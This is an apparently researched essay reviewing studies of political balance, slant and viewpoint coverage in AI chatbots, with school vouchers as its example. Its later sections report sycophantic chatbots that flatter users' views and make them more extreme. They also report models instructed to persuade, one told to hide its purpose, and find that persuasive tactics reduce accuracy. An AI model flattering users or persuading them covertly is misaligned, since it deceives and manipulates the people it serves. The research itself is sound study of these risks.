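| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

The balanced answer was the equal-approval point on 60% of issues, and no other type of answer was on more than 15%. Measuring imbalance by the ratio or by the less satisfied side gave the same 60%. The two sides gave almost the same ratings to answers that agreed with them (0.74 and 0.75), so there is little sign that one side rated more harshly overall.

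On average, each group's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that took the group's own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion (26% among conservatives) and moving money from the police to social services (14% among liberals). The researchers attribute these larger drops to readers who objected to seeing the other side included at all.

Vouchers were among the easier issues, and the best answers reached 0.70 on both sides. Every chatbot's default answers except Grok's leaned liberal overall, but most default answers on vouchers were more popular with supporters, the conservative side. So a chatbot's overall slant doesn't reliably predict which side its answer on vouchers will favor.

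Grok's default answers show why a small gap between the two sides' scores isn't enough. They scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals, as even as the balanced answers, but reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. On the others, at least one alternative scored higher with one side and no lower with the other.

Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and an AI model sorted the comments. Participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. When they disliked a balanced answer, they called it one-sided or unbalanced in 45% of their comments. This fits the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

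### How much follows from the approval scores

The scores are more reliable for types of answer than for single texts. About 19 people read each of the 1,600 answers, while the score for one type of answer on one issue combines ratings of ten texts from roughly 190 people. Stray and colleagues report that every issue has an answer scoring above 0.60 with both sides, but this score is the average for a type of answer over ten prompts, so a particular balanced text on vouchers could score considerably lower.

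The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most were women, and the average age was 40. The researchers ran short of conservatives and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more. Conservatives who take paid online surveys may be more comfortable with AI than those who don't. If so, the study would overestimate how much conservatives in general like balanced answers.

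All the answers were limited to about 150 words, so the defaults weren't quite what users of these chatbots would see. A much tighter limit had a large effect on the Washington Post's test of ChatGPT, according to a forum post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. When its author repeated the test, about 80% of answers gave only left-leaning arguments, similar to the Post's result. Removing a 30-word limit cut this to 62%, and removing the rest of the system prompt cut it to 34%. A limit of 150 words leaves room for both sides and probably distorts answers less, but longer defaults might still have scored differently.

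Only GPT-5.4 wrote balanced answers. Comparing them with its own default and partisan answers is reasonably fair because the same model wrote all of them, although the balanced answers went through an extra round of drafting. If they differ from Claude's or Gemini's answers, the difference could come from the balance, the model or both. Claude's default answers, at 0.64 and 0.70, were already fairly close to GPT-5.4's balanced ones, and Claude might have done better with the same instructions.

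Approval fell when the prompt was politically charged, especially for the default answers. The participants hadn't written these prompts, so a voucher supporter who read the parent's question about disabled children was judging a reply to someone she disagreed with, and may have disliked the question as much as the reply. But the replies to charged prompts may also be worse. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares the claims in chatbots' answers with those in real online discussions, and reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief.

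It is also unclear what people mean when they call an answer fair. The PARETO participants hardly distinguished between whether a text fairly included their view and whether they liked it, a distinction Stray originally thought essential. Their ratings for approval, fairness, bias and inclusion rose and fell together, and their agreement that an answer was fair dropped by no more than 2% on average between an answer for their own side and a balanced one. Readers apparently found an answer that left out their opponents about as fair as one that included them. High scores from one side are therefore weak evidence that an answer is fair, and the evidence has to come from people on opposite sides rating the same text highly.

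Even the best types of answer rarely scored above 0.70, and the highest achievable score may be lower on harder subjects. Stray guessed, for example, that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. PARETO contains no such question because it covers only domestic policies and the researchers deliberately left out disputes about facts. They expect readers to penalize misleading arguments, which would encourage accurate answers, but they haven't tested this. On factual questions, a text that pleases both sides could also create false balance.

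The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or learned anything about vouchers. People who approved of an answer were more likely to say they would trust the AI and use it again, which is encouraging for a company that wants to sell a balanced chatbot. But they said so after reading one short text, with no rival chatbot on offer. Finding out whether users stay with a balanced chatbot would take a different kind of experiment.

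### Asking people which party an answer favours

An earlier study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people about slant instead of approval. The researchers put 30 political questions, including one on school vouchers, to 24 models from eight companies. Americans then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

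On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. This agreement is the study's best evidence of a slant, because Democrats had no obvious reason to accuse a chatbot of favouring their own party. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's, whose average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

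The researchers then prompted the models to be neutral. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. With the neutrality prompt, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in the neutral answers. Readers also rated these answers as better. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

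The neutral answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. A measure of perceived slant can't show whether readers responded to better arguments for the other side or just to a more cautious tone. Tone may partly explain their responses, since the even-handedness instruction tested in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* made Claude more consistent in tone but not in helpfulness.

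The Hoover Institution reports that Westwood called neutrality "a moving target" at a meeting in March 2025, because people's views of a model's slant vary with their ideology and the topic. Hall accepts that an accurate answer may not seem neutral and that a neutral tone can favour the status quo.

### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many viewpoints an answer represents. They turn the Overton pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues described into a fraction:

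coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / viewpoints people hold on the question

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. For example, the researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws and a mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. Since 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and about 5% held the mixed position, the same answer would score 0.66.

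The study covered 60 questions and had 1,208 participants, chosen to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on each of three questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented that opinion, and voted on other people's opinions. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members' average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented").

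The models' OvertonScores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Answers that covered just one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.69. On the weighted version of the score, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below a hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on each question. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

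These results look much worse than PARETO's, but part of the difference comes from the cut-off. An approval score of 0.70 corresponds to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people had rated representation as they rated approval, both sides of the voucher debate would have just missed the cut-off, and PARETO's best answers on vouchers would have had zero coverage.

The groups were also small. Each of the 1,208 participants answered three of 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents, and a viewpoint held by 5% of them rests on the ratings of about three people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that any coverage score depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them and how the researchers handled disagreement among the judges. Letting participants' votes define the groups avoids relying on a researcher's list, but a view that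 nobody in a sample of 60 holds can't appear.

Surveys like these cost too much to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. They replaced the human ratings with predictions for one model at a time, and the resulting scores ranked the models much as people had, with an average correlation of 0.88. But Gemini's predictions gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, compared with 0.23 from people's own ratings, a large error given how close most models' scores are. Gemini was also given each person's written opinion and their ratings of other answers to the same question, a big advantage that a developer with a new question about vouchers wouldn't have.

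Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared OvertonScores with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's slant scores for seven models on 15 shared questions. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues see as a potential trade-off. With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. Still, the same model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but ranked second for political slant in the slant study.

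### A refusal and a very long answer

None of the three studies was designed to compare refusals or very long surveys of opinion with ordinary answers, but the definitions suggest how each would score. Suppose again that the public holds three views: for vouchers, against them, and against all state-funded schools.

| Measure | Refusal | Short balanced answer | Very long survey of views |
|---|---|---|---|
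| Perceived slant | Probably close to neutral | Close to neutral | Close to neutral if the tone is even |
| Coverage | 0 of 3 views | 2 of 3 views | Up to 3 of 3 views |
| Equal approval, two sides | Equal but low | Probably the best | Equal but perhaps lower |

Readers can find little that is partisan in a refusal, so a developer who trained only for low slant could end up with a chatbot that avoids every political question. Measuring coverage would reveal this problem, because supporters and opponents would both find their views missing. A refusal would also fail the test of maximum equal approval if both sides preferred some other answer, which seems likely because PRISM's participants gave refusals lower ratings.

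Stray and colleagues object that an answer's OvertonScore always improves when the answer includes more perspectives, even though longer answers are harder to read and one group may dislike seeing another's view. The formula does reward added perspectives, but the measured score may not rise, because a viewpoint counts only if its holders feel represented. A voucher supporter who finds only one line about her case, on the third page, might give the answer a 3, and her view would then count as missing.

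Maximum equal approval takes account of the reader's patience, but the answer it selects depends on how many sides the researcher recognises. Suppose the short answer scores 0.70 with supporters, 0.68 with opponents and 0.30 with the group that wants no state-funded schools, while the long one scores 0.62, 0.62 and 0.60. If only supporters and opponents count as sides, the long answer is not on the frontier because both prefer the short one. If the third group also counts, both answers are on the frontier, and the long one is selected because its largest gap is 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the short one.

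## Whether balance and agreement come at the cost of truth and of minority views

Both sides of a debate can strongly approve of an answer that is false. Suppose supporters and opponents of school vouchers all believe that voucher pupils' exam results rose, but studies show no change. A chatbot that repeats this belief will please both sides and misinform them. It can also please both sides while ignoring a small third group that neither side thinks about. How serious these risks are depends on the kind of question and the chatbot's design.

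### Questions of fact, questions of value and mixtures

"Did voucher pupils' test scores rise?" is a factual question, and the number of people who believe each answer doesn't settle it. "Should parents or the state decide what a child learns?" is a question of values, which no study could settle. "Should the state give parents vouchers?" involves both. One person might support vouchers because she thinks they raise scores, and change her mind if she learned they don't. Another might support them whatever happens to scores, because he thinks the choice belongs to parents.

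Each design has different weaknesses on these questions:

| Question | Representative feedback | Consensus assistant | Ecosystem of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did test scores rise? | Raters may reward a popular mistake | It may drop a finding that one side dislikes | Each chatbot may cite only the studies that suit it |
| Should parents or the state decide? | The majority's values may shape the default answer | It may cover the conflict with a phrase everyone accepts | Users may hear only one outlook, though in full |
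| Should the state offer vouchers? | Raters may mark down accurate results because they dislike the conclusion | A compromise may rest on a claim nobody checked | Users of rival chatbots may end up disagreeing about the facts too |

Representative feedback is least suited to factual questions, since a sample of the public shows a developer what people believe about test scores, for example, and not what the scores were. An ecosystem of rival chatbots suits questions of value, where a convinced supporter can make the best case for each outlook, but the chatbots can each rely on different facts.

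### False balance

Stray and colleagues used their balanced format, which gives each side one paragraph, only for disputes about values. The format could mislead people on a factual question. Suppose ten careful studies of a voucher programme found no gain in test scores and one small study found a large gain. If an answer described the ten studies in one paragraph and the small one in another of the same length, every sentence might be true, but a parent would think that researchers were evenly split.

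Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They add that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints. A developer who wants equal material from each side may then have to use worse sources for one, perhaps even misinformation.

One reply is that balance should apply only to values. The chatbot would state the evidence once and then explain what each side makes of it:

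"Ten of the eleven studies found no gain in test scores. Opponents conclude that the money would do more good in public schools. Supporters reply that parents also choose schools for safety or religion, and that the choice should be theirs."

This works as long as both sides agree on which parts of a question are factual, and they often don't. "Do vouchers harm public schools?" sounds factual, but the answer depends on what counts as harm. Anyone can look up a school's budget, but an opponent of vouchers may count every cut as harm, while a supporter may say that a school with fewer pupils needs less money. Even the sentence about test scores involves a choice, because a supporter might think that graduation rates are a better measure.

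Stray and colleagues think facts and values are entangled in most real controversies. People's values influence which sources and methods they trust, and learning what a policy does can change what they value. The researchers suspect that most disputes about facts are really about sources and interpretation.

If they are right, a developer can't sort whole questions neatly into facts and values. Sorting individual sentences is easier. Anyone can check "The school's budget fell by 6%", whereas a chatbot should put "opponents say" before "vouchers harmed the school". Disputes about which studies to trust remain difficult, but a chatbot can at least explain how the studies differ. For example, one might have compared children who won and lost a lottery for vouchers, while another compared children whose parents had chosen different schools.

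### Reward models trained on facts

Training a model to value truth may not prevent political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, and most of the models leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements. One contained questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, another covered facts from Wikipedia, and a third covered science. Other AI models wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. The researchers used three sizes of Pythia, a small open model, which made 12 combinations of model size and collection. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the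 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The models' political lean varied by topic. They favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions and renewable energy, but right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty. On education, they favoured the two sides almost equally.

It is tempting to conclude that the truth itself leans left, but the experiment doesn't show this. Partisan statements usually contain a value judgement. If a reward model scores "Workers deserve strong unions" above its opposite, that doesn't make the statement a fact. There are several other possible explanations:

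- **Political content in the training data.** The researchers found very little. About 2% of the tempting questions and less than 1% of the other collections had anything to do with politics, and the researchers removed this material before training.
- **Style.** False statements and right-leaning statements might share some habit of wording, such as using "not" more often. To check, the researchers trained a very simple model that looks only at short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts but no clear relationship to the other results, so style probably explains only part of the lean.
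- **Pretraining.** The models may already have associated accurate-sounding text with left-leaning positions, so that training on facts raised the scores of both. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which appeared later, fits this explanation, but Fulay and colleagues did not test it.
- **The political statements.** GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs. The researchers told it to match the two statements in style and length and checked the results, but they acknowledge that it could have introduced a bias of its own.

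Pretraining seems the most likely of these causes, although the researchers leave the question open. Their largest model was small by today's standards, and they did not use the reward models to train a chatbot. The result is a good reason to check a model for slant after training it for accuracy, but it is weak evidence that an accurate chatbot has to lean left.

Later work has also questioned whether a left lean is always a fault. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, asked seven chatbots to rank five moral principles. All seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives tend to emphasise more than liberals do. The researchers distinguish bias, which involves distorted or closed-minded judgement, from a difference in moral priorities. A chatbot that ranks fairness to poor pupils above parental authority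 might oppose vouchers without making a false statement, and training it on facts would not change its position.

Neuman and colleagues attribute chatbots' general liberal lean to liberal training texts, human feedback, the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics, and safety training, but they did not test Fulay and colleagues' result. They also relied partly on chatbots' explanations of their own answers, and they admit these explanations are unreliable. Calling the lean a difference of principle doesn't make it neutral. A conservative parent has reason to complain about an answer based on someone else's priorities, even if all its facts are right.

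### Whether opponents catch errors

Stray and colleagues hope that seeking equal approval from both sides will itself make answers more accurate. Suppose the pro-voucher paragraph of a balanced answer claims that every voucher pupil does better. Opponents of vouchers will give the answer a low rating. A more careful version might regain their approval while losing little from supporters, so the method would select it. The researchers cite a recent study in which a similarly partisan process worked well for crowdsourced fact-checking.

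They also suggest that if accurate arguments persuade people better than weak ones, balanced answers will lead readers towards true beliefs. They leave both ideas to future research.

There are reasons for doubt. Readers can object only to errors they notice, so a falsehood that both sides believe would survive. Readers may also punish truths they dislike. Suppose an answer reports accurately that voucher pupils did poorly in exams, and these invented scores show how each side rates it with and without that sentence:

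| Version | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the exam results | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Without the exam results | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Both versions are on the Pareto frontier, so the rule selects the second because its approval gap is smaller. In this case, favoring equal approval means the parent never learns about the exams, which an honest adviser would have mentioned.

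Asking readers directly whether an answer is accurate might not help much. Stray and colleagues cite research on news in which people's ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty behaved like a single overall judgement. A reader who dislikes an article for political reasons may therefore also call it inaccurate.

An experiment could test the hypothesis by planting known errors in balanced answers about vouchers. Some errors would help supporters, some would help opponents, and some would flatter both. If approval fell for the first two kinds but not the third, a developer would know that each side catches errors that help the other, and that someone else has to catch the errors that flatter both.

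### Agreement as a goal

The Habermas Machine has the same weakness because its goal, as Tessler and colleagues describe it, is "maximizing group approval ratings". If all five members of a group wrongly believe that voucher pupils' scores rose, nothing in the procedure checks that claim against the studies before it enters the group's statement.

People may also trust such a statement too much. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. He fears that the system could become a "consensus machine" that people treat as a solution to political disagreement. People could then mistake a group's majority opinion for an objective finding.

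Some critics object to agreement as a goal even when the facts are right. The designers of the Habermas Machine named it after Habermas because, they say, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces and whether it includes people with different moral views. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe's main objection is that Habermas did not say deliberation should aim at consensus.

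Palomo Hernández explains that Habermas thought people had to be open to agreement but did not have to reach it. Without that openness, he thought, they would only be trying to impose their positions on each other. In 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, a supporter and an opponent of vouchers who answer each other's reasons and still disagree have deliberated well. Habermas Machine sessions do not end this way, because each one produces a winning statement.

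*Deliberation without Consensus*, by contrast, argues that Habermas aims for consensus and is wrong to do so, because a completed consensus would end public argument. It recommends that people deliberate to understand each other and then vote. The two readings of Habermas can't both be right, but they lead to similar advice for a designer, which is to let a discussion end in disagreement.

A machine that has to produce agreement will tend to use vague phrases, such as "another school" in the invented voucher group's case. In Zaghouani's example from transport policy, 12 people in a group of 200 want vehicles that wheelchair users can board. The draft statement promises "inclusive design", which hardly anyone could oppose, but doesn't mention wheelchairs.

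Zaghouani proposes to choose the statement with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Endorsement is how much participants are likely to approve of the statement. Coverage measures how well the statement reflects all the opinion groups, and diversity measures how well it reflects the minority groups. Erasure measures how far it leaves out important objections. The weights α, β, γ and δ determine how much each measure counts. Participants could also challenge a phrase that misrepresents them, and each statement would have to name the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The voucher group's statement might then end with "We did not agree on whether public money should pay for religious teaching."

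A policymaker would learn more from that sentence than from "another school". But Zaghouani reports no results for the proposal, and a high value of α would bring back the old problem. Somebody also has to set the weights, and Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for them before the discussion starts.

Critics also fear that AI mediation takes the conflict out of politics. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes this charge against treating technology as the cure for democracy's problems. One reason for concern is the choice of questions. Palomo Hernández notes that the designers removed "extremist" and "offensive" questions without defining either term. The model that wrote the questions also worked from the designers' own examples of "potentially divisive" ones. This method can miss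 issues that people currently regard as settled, and political change often begins when somebody disputes such an issue. For example, few people now dispute that the state should run schools at all, so the question might never appear on the list.

The designers have partial answers to these criticisms. Palomo Hernández quotes them as acknowledging that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation, and notes that they first spoke of consensus but later preferred "common ground". They consider agreement a prerequisite for collective action, and a school board does have to decide whether to fund vouchers. They can point out that statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than proportional weight. As for the choice of subjects, Palomo Hernández accepts that participants could use the machine on questions they had picked themselves.

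The need to reach a decision is a better defence of a mediator than of a general chatbot, because a parent who asks a chatbot about vouchers isn't voting on anything.

### Who is left out

A readable answer can't include every view, so somebody has to decide which ones to include. Stray and colleagues suggest counting the people who hold each view. The developer then doesn't have to judge each idea, but the chatbot's answers depend on current opinion. In 1800, an answer about who should vote, balanced this way, would have left out women's suffrage because too few people supported it.

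Most fringe ideas never prevail, and giving each of them a paragraph would leave the parent with too much to read. A chatbot can leave a rare view out of its default answer and still explain it fully when a user asks. This doesn't help people who have never heard of the view, but it doesn't make the view harder to find either.

Choosing which views to include by how many people hold them also lets in ideas that others consider dangerous. Stray and colleagues accept this because they think a group shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy, but they make exceptions for extreme cases such as incitement to violence.

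Balance can also insult people when the question is about their own rights. Suppose the mother of a disabled boy asks whether private schools that take vouchers should be free to turn him away. A balanced answer would give her one paragraph on equal treatment and another on the cost of special equipment. Some participants in Stray and colleagues' study objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that applying cost-benefit analysis to moral problems felt dehumanising.

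Refusing to answer could be worse, since Fisher and colleagues warn that it might keep members of a minority from learning their rights. The current legal requirements for private schools are largely a factual matter, so the chatbot should tell the mother plainly what they are before discussing what the law ought to be.

If everyone's approval counts equally, a parent has no more say over what the law should be than a taxpayer without children. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to this in the title of their letter to the journal *Science*, *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*. But giving more weight to people with more at stake requires a judgement about whose stakes are higher. The head of a small religious school might say that its survival depends on choosing its own pupils, and a developer who rejected that claim would be taking a side.

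Some religious believers complain instead that neither side of the balanced answer describes the dispute as they see it. A mainstream chatbot might defend school vouchers as a fair chance for poorer families, especially if it puts care and fairness first, as the chatbots in Neuman and colleagues' study did. A devout father might also support vouchers, but because he believes that God made parents responsible for their children's education, and the answer would leave that reason out.

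Other believers reject both conclusions. Imagine a family that teaches its children at home for religious reasons. It opposes vouchers because it fears that public money will bring government inspectors into religious schools, but it has no wish to protect the budgets of public schools. If 2% of the public share this view, the three designs would probably treat the family as follows:

| Design | What the family gets | What might help |
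|---|---|---|
| Representative feedback | Only 20 of 1,000 raters share its view, so the answer probably describes two other sides | More weight for small groups |
| Consensus assistant | About one random group of five in ten includes anybody who shares its view, and the final statement may reduce the objection to "respect for families" | A sentence that names the unresolved conflict |
| Ecosystem of chatbots | A chatbot from its own tradition can argue from its own beliefs | An independent check of the chatbot's factual claims |

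The ecosystem serves this family best if somebody builds the right chatbot. A general Christian chatbot might recommend vouchers and leave the family as poorly represented as before. Even a chatbot that fully shares the family's views could wrongly claim that every voucher programme has led to government control of religious schools. Its users would have little reason to doubt the claim, and the people most likely to object would be using other chatbots.

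## What happens when people choose a chatbot that shares their views

The case for an ecosystem of chatbots allows individual chatbots to be slanted, but it depends on either people comparing what rival chatbots tell them or the slants cancelling out across the country. If the slants cancel out, public debate stays balanced even though most users hear one side. Simple arithmetic shows how they could fail to cancel. It is harder to establish whether people compare chatbots, but in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, most participants preferred one that agreed with them.

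### Variety on offer and variety in use

Suppose three chatbots answer questions about school vouchers. One argues against vouchers and scores −1, one gives balanced answers and scores 0, and one argues for vouchers and scores +1. The simple average is 0, so the list of products looks balanced. But if 70% of people use the first, 27% the second and 3% the third, the average weighted by use is

0.70 × (−1) + 0.27 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 = −0.67

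Launching more chatbots doesn't change the weighted average unless people move to them. If ten new pro-voucher chatbots only divided the 3% among themselves, the simple average would rise to +0.77, but the weighted average would stay at −0.67.

A weighted average of 0 isn't enough either. If each user stays with one chatbot, only those with the balanced one hear both sides:

| Use of the anti-voucher, balanced and pro-voucher chatbots | Average weighted by use | Users who hear both sides |
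|---|---|---|
| 70%, 27%, 3% | −0.67 | 27% |
| 48.5%, 3%, 48.5% | 0 | 3% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0 | 90% |

When 48.5% of people use each partisan chatbot, the slants cancel out, but almost nobody sees an opposing view. Comparing answers would help if people did it often. If users of the partisan chatbots asked the opposing chatbot one question in ten, the weighted average in the first market would move only from −0.67 to −0.54.

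### Which chatbot people pick

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots, both running on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to convey left-leaning principles, and the other had the equivalent right-leaning sources and instructions. The menu named some of the outlets each would search, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't label either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

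At these rates, two thirds of people would use the left-leaning chatbot in a country with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The average weighted by use would be −0.33, although the menu offers one chatbot on each side. Some moderates may have trusted The Guardian more than Newsmax, so their choice wasn't necessarily political, but it would still affect what they read about vouchers.

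People also like a chatbot to agree with them in conversation. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy". Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied it in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press, participants gave their view on a subject such as gun control and then talked with a chatbot that validated their beliefs, one that challenged them, or one without special instructions. They consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose them over the challenging ones.

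They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which makes users less likely to compare chatbots with different values. A voucher supporter who thinks her chatbot is telling the truth has no reason to consult another, and if she does, she may dismiss it as partisan.

The preference isn't universal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment, not specific to politics, in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

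People may also want different things when they judge an answer and when they chat. In the Free Systems essay, Andrew Hall recalls his study with Westwood and Grimmer, in which Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. He suggests that people may be torn between wanting neutrality on reflection and enjoying being told what they want to hear. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues approved of balanced answers only slightly less than of answers for their own side, so a balanced chatbot could probably keep some partisan users. None of these experiments offered people openly liberal, conservative and balanced chatbots and checked which they were still using months later.

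### How far a partisan chatbot moves its users

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to the subjects conservatives usually support than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to them.

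Participants also played a mayor dividing money among four areas. They proposed a budget, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each area's share of the budget when people talked with a chatbot whose political views opposed their own.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
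|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are substantial changes after an average of about five exchanges, although the Republicans' change on veterans could be due to chance. Chatbots also influenced people who already shared their views. In all four areas, these people changed their budgets significantly more in the chatbot's direction than people who used the neutral one. The results on opinions were less consistent. Republicans didn't become significantly more favourable to conservative policies after talking with the conservative chatbot, probably because their support was already so strong that the scale left little room for an increase.

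Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their experiments included 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a set position, then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by about 9. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

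A chatbot that merely leans left or right would presumably persuade less, since these models were told to persuade, but the builder of a partisan chatbot could give the same instruction. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than strategies such as storytelling or appeals to a person's moral values did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A builder also doesn't need a leading model. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive replies, which raised the effect of the small, open Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

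One-sided information seems to affect people's attitudes more than flattery does. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that validated users made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. They attributed this to the one-sided presentation of facts, and users' enjoyment of the conversation to the validation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Slanted search results strongly affected attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. So a friendly conservative chatbot that gives both sides' evidence on vouchers might please its users without making them more extreme, though the researchers didn't test such a chatbot on people who had chosen it.

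Whether partisan chatbots divide a country or push it in one direction depends on who uses them. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equal in number, their average support for vouchers is 30 and 70 out of 100, and any slanted chatbot moves its users by 5 points:

| Situation | Liberals | Conservatives | National average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses a chatbot | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
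| Each side uses its own chatbot | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone uses one anti-voucher chatbot | 25 | 65 | 45 | 40 |

With a chatbot for each side, the national average stays the same, but the two sides move further apart and may find it harder to agree on a policy. A single slanted chatbot doesn't change the gap between them but moves everyone towards its own position, which could decide a close referendum. The 70/27/3 market would produce some of both effects. The example probably overstates the division, because people who already hold a strong view have less room to move, as the Republicans in Fisher and colleagues' study did.

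### Whether a label protects people

Fisher and colleagues found little evidence that knowing a chatbot is biased protects people from its influence. About 54% of people who talked with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and it seemed to influence them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. However, the comparison was small, and the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in some comparisons. These results matter for open labels, which are supposed to make partisan chatbots acceptable by telling users about the bias.

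Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned what people were told about a chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 people in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that the content came from AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

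The AI notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking with a chatbot. At least 98% knew even without the notice. People who saw the instructions learned something new, and they argued back more. The researchers can't tell which part of the disclosure worked, and they warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

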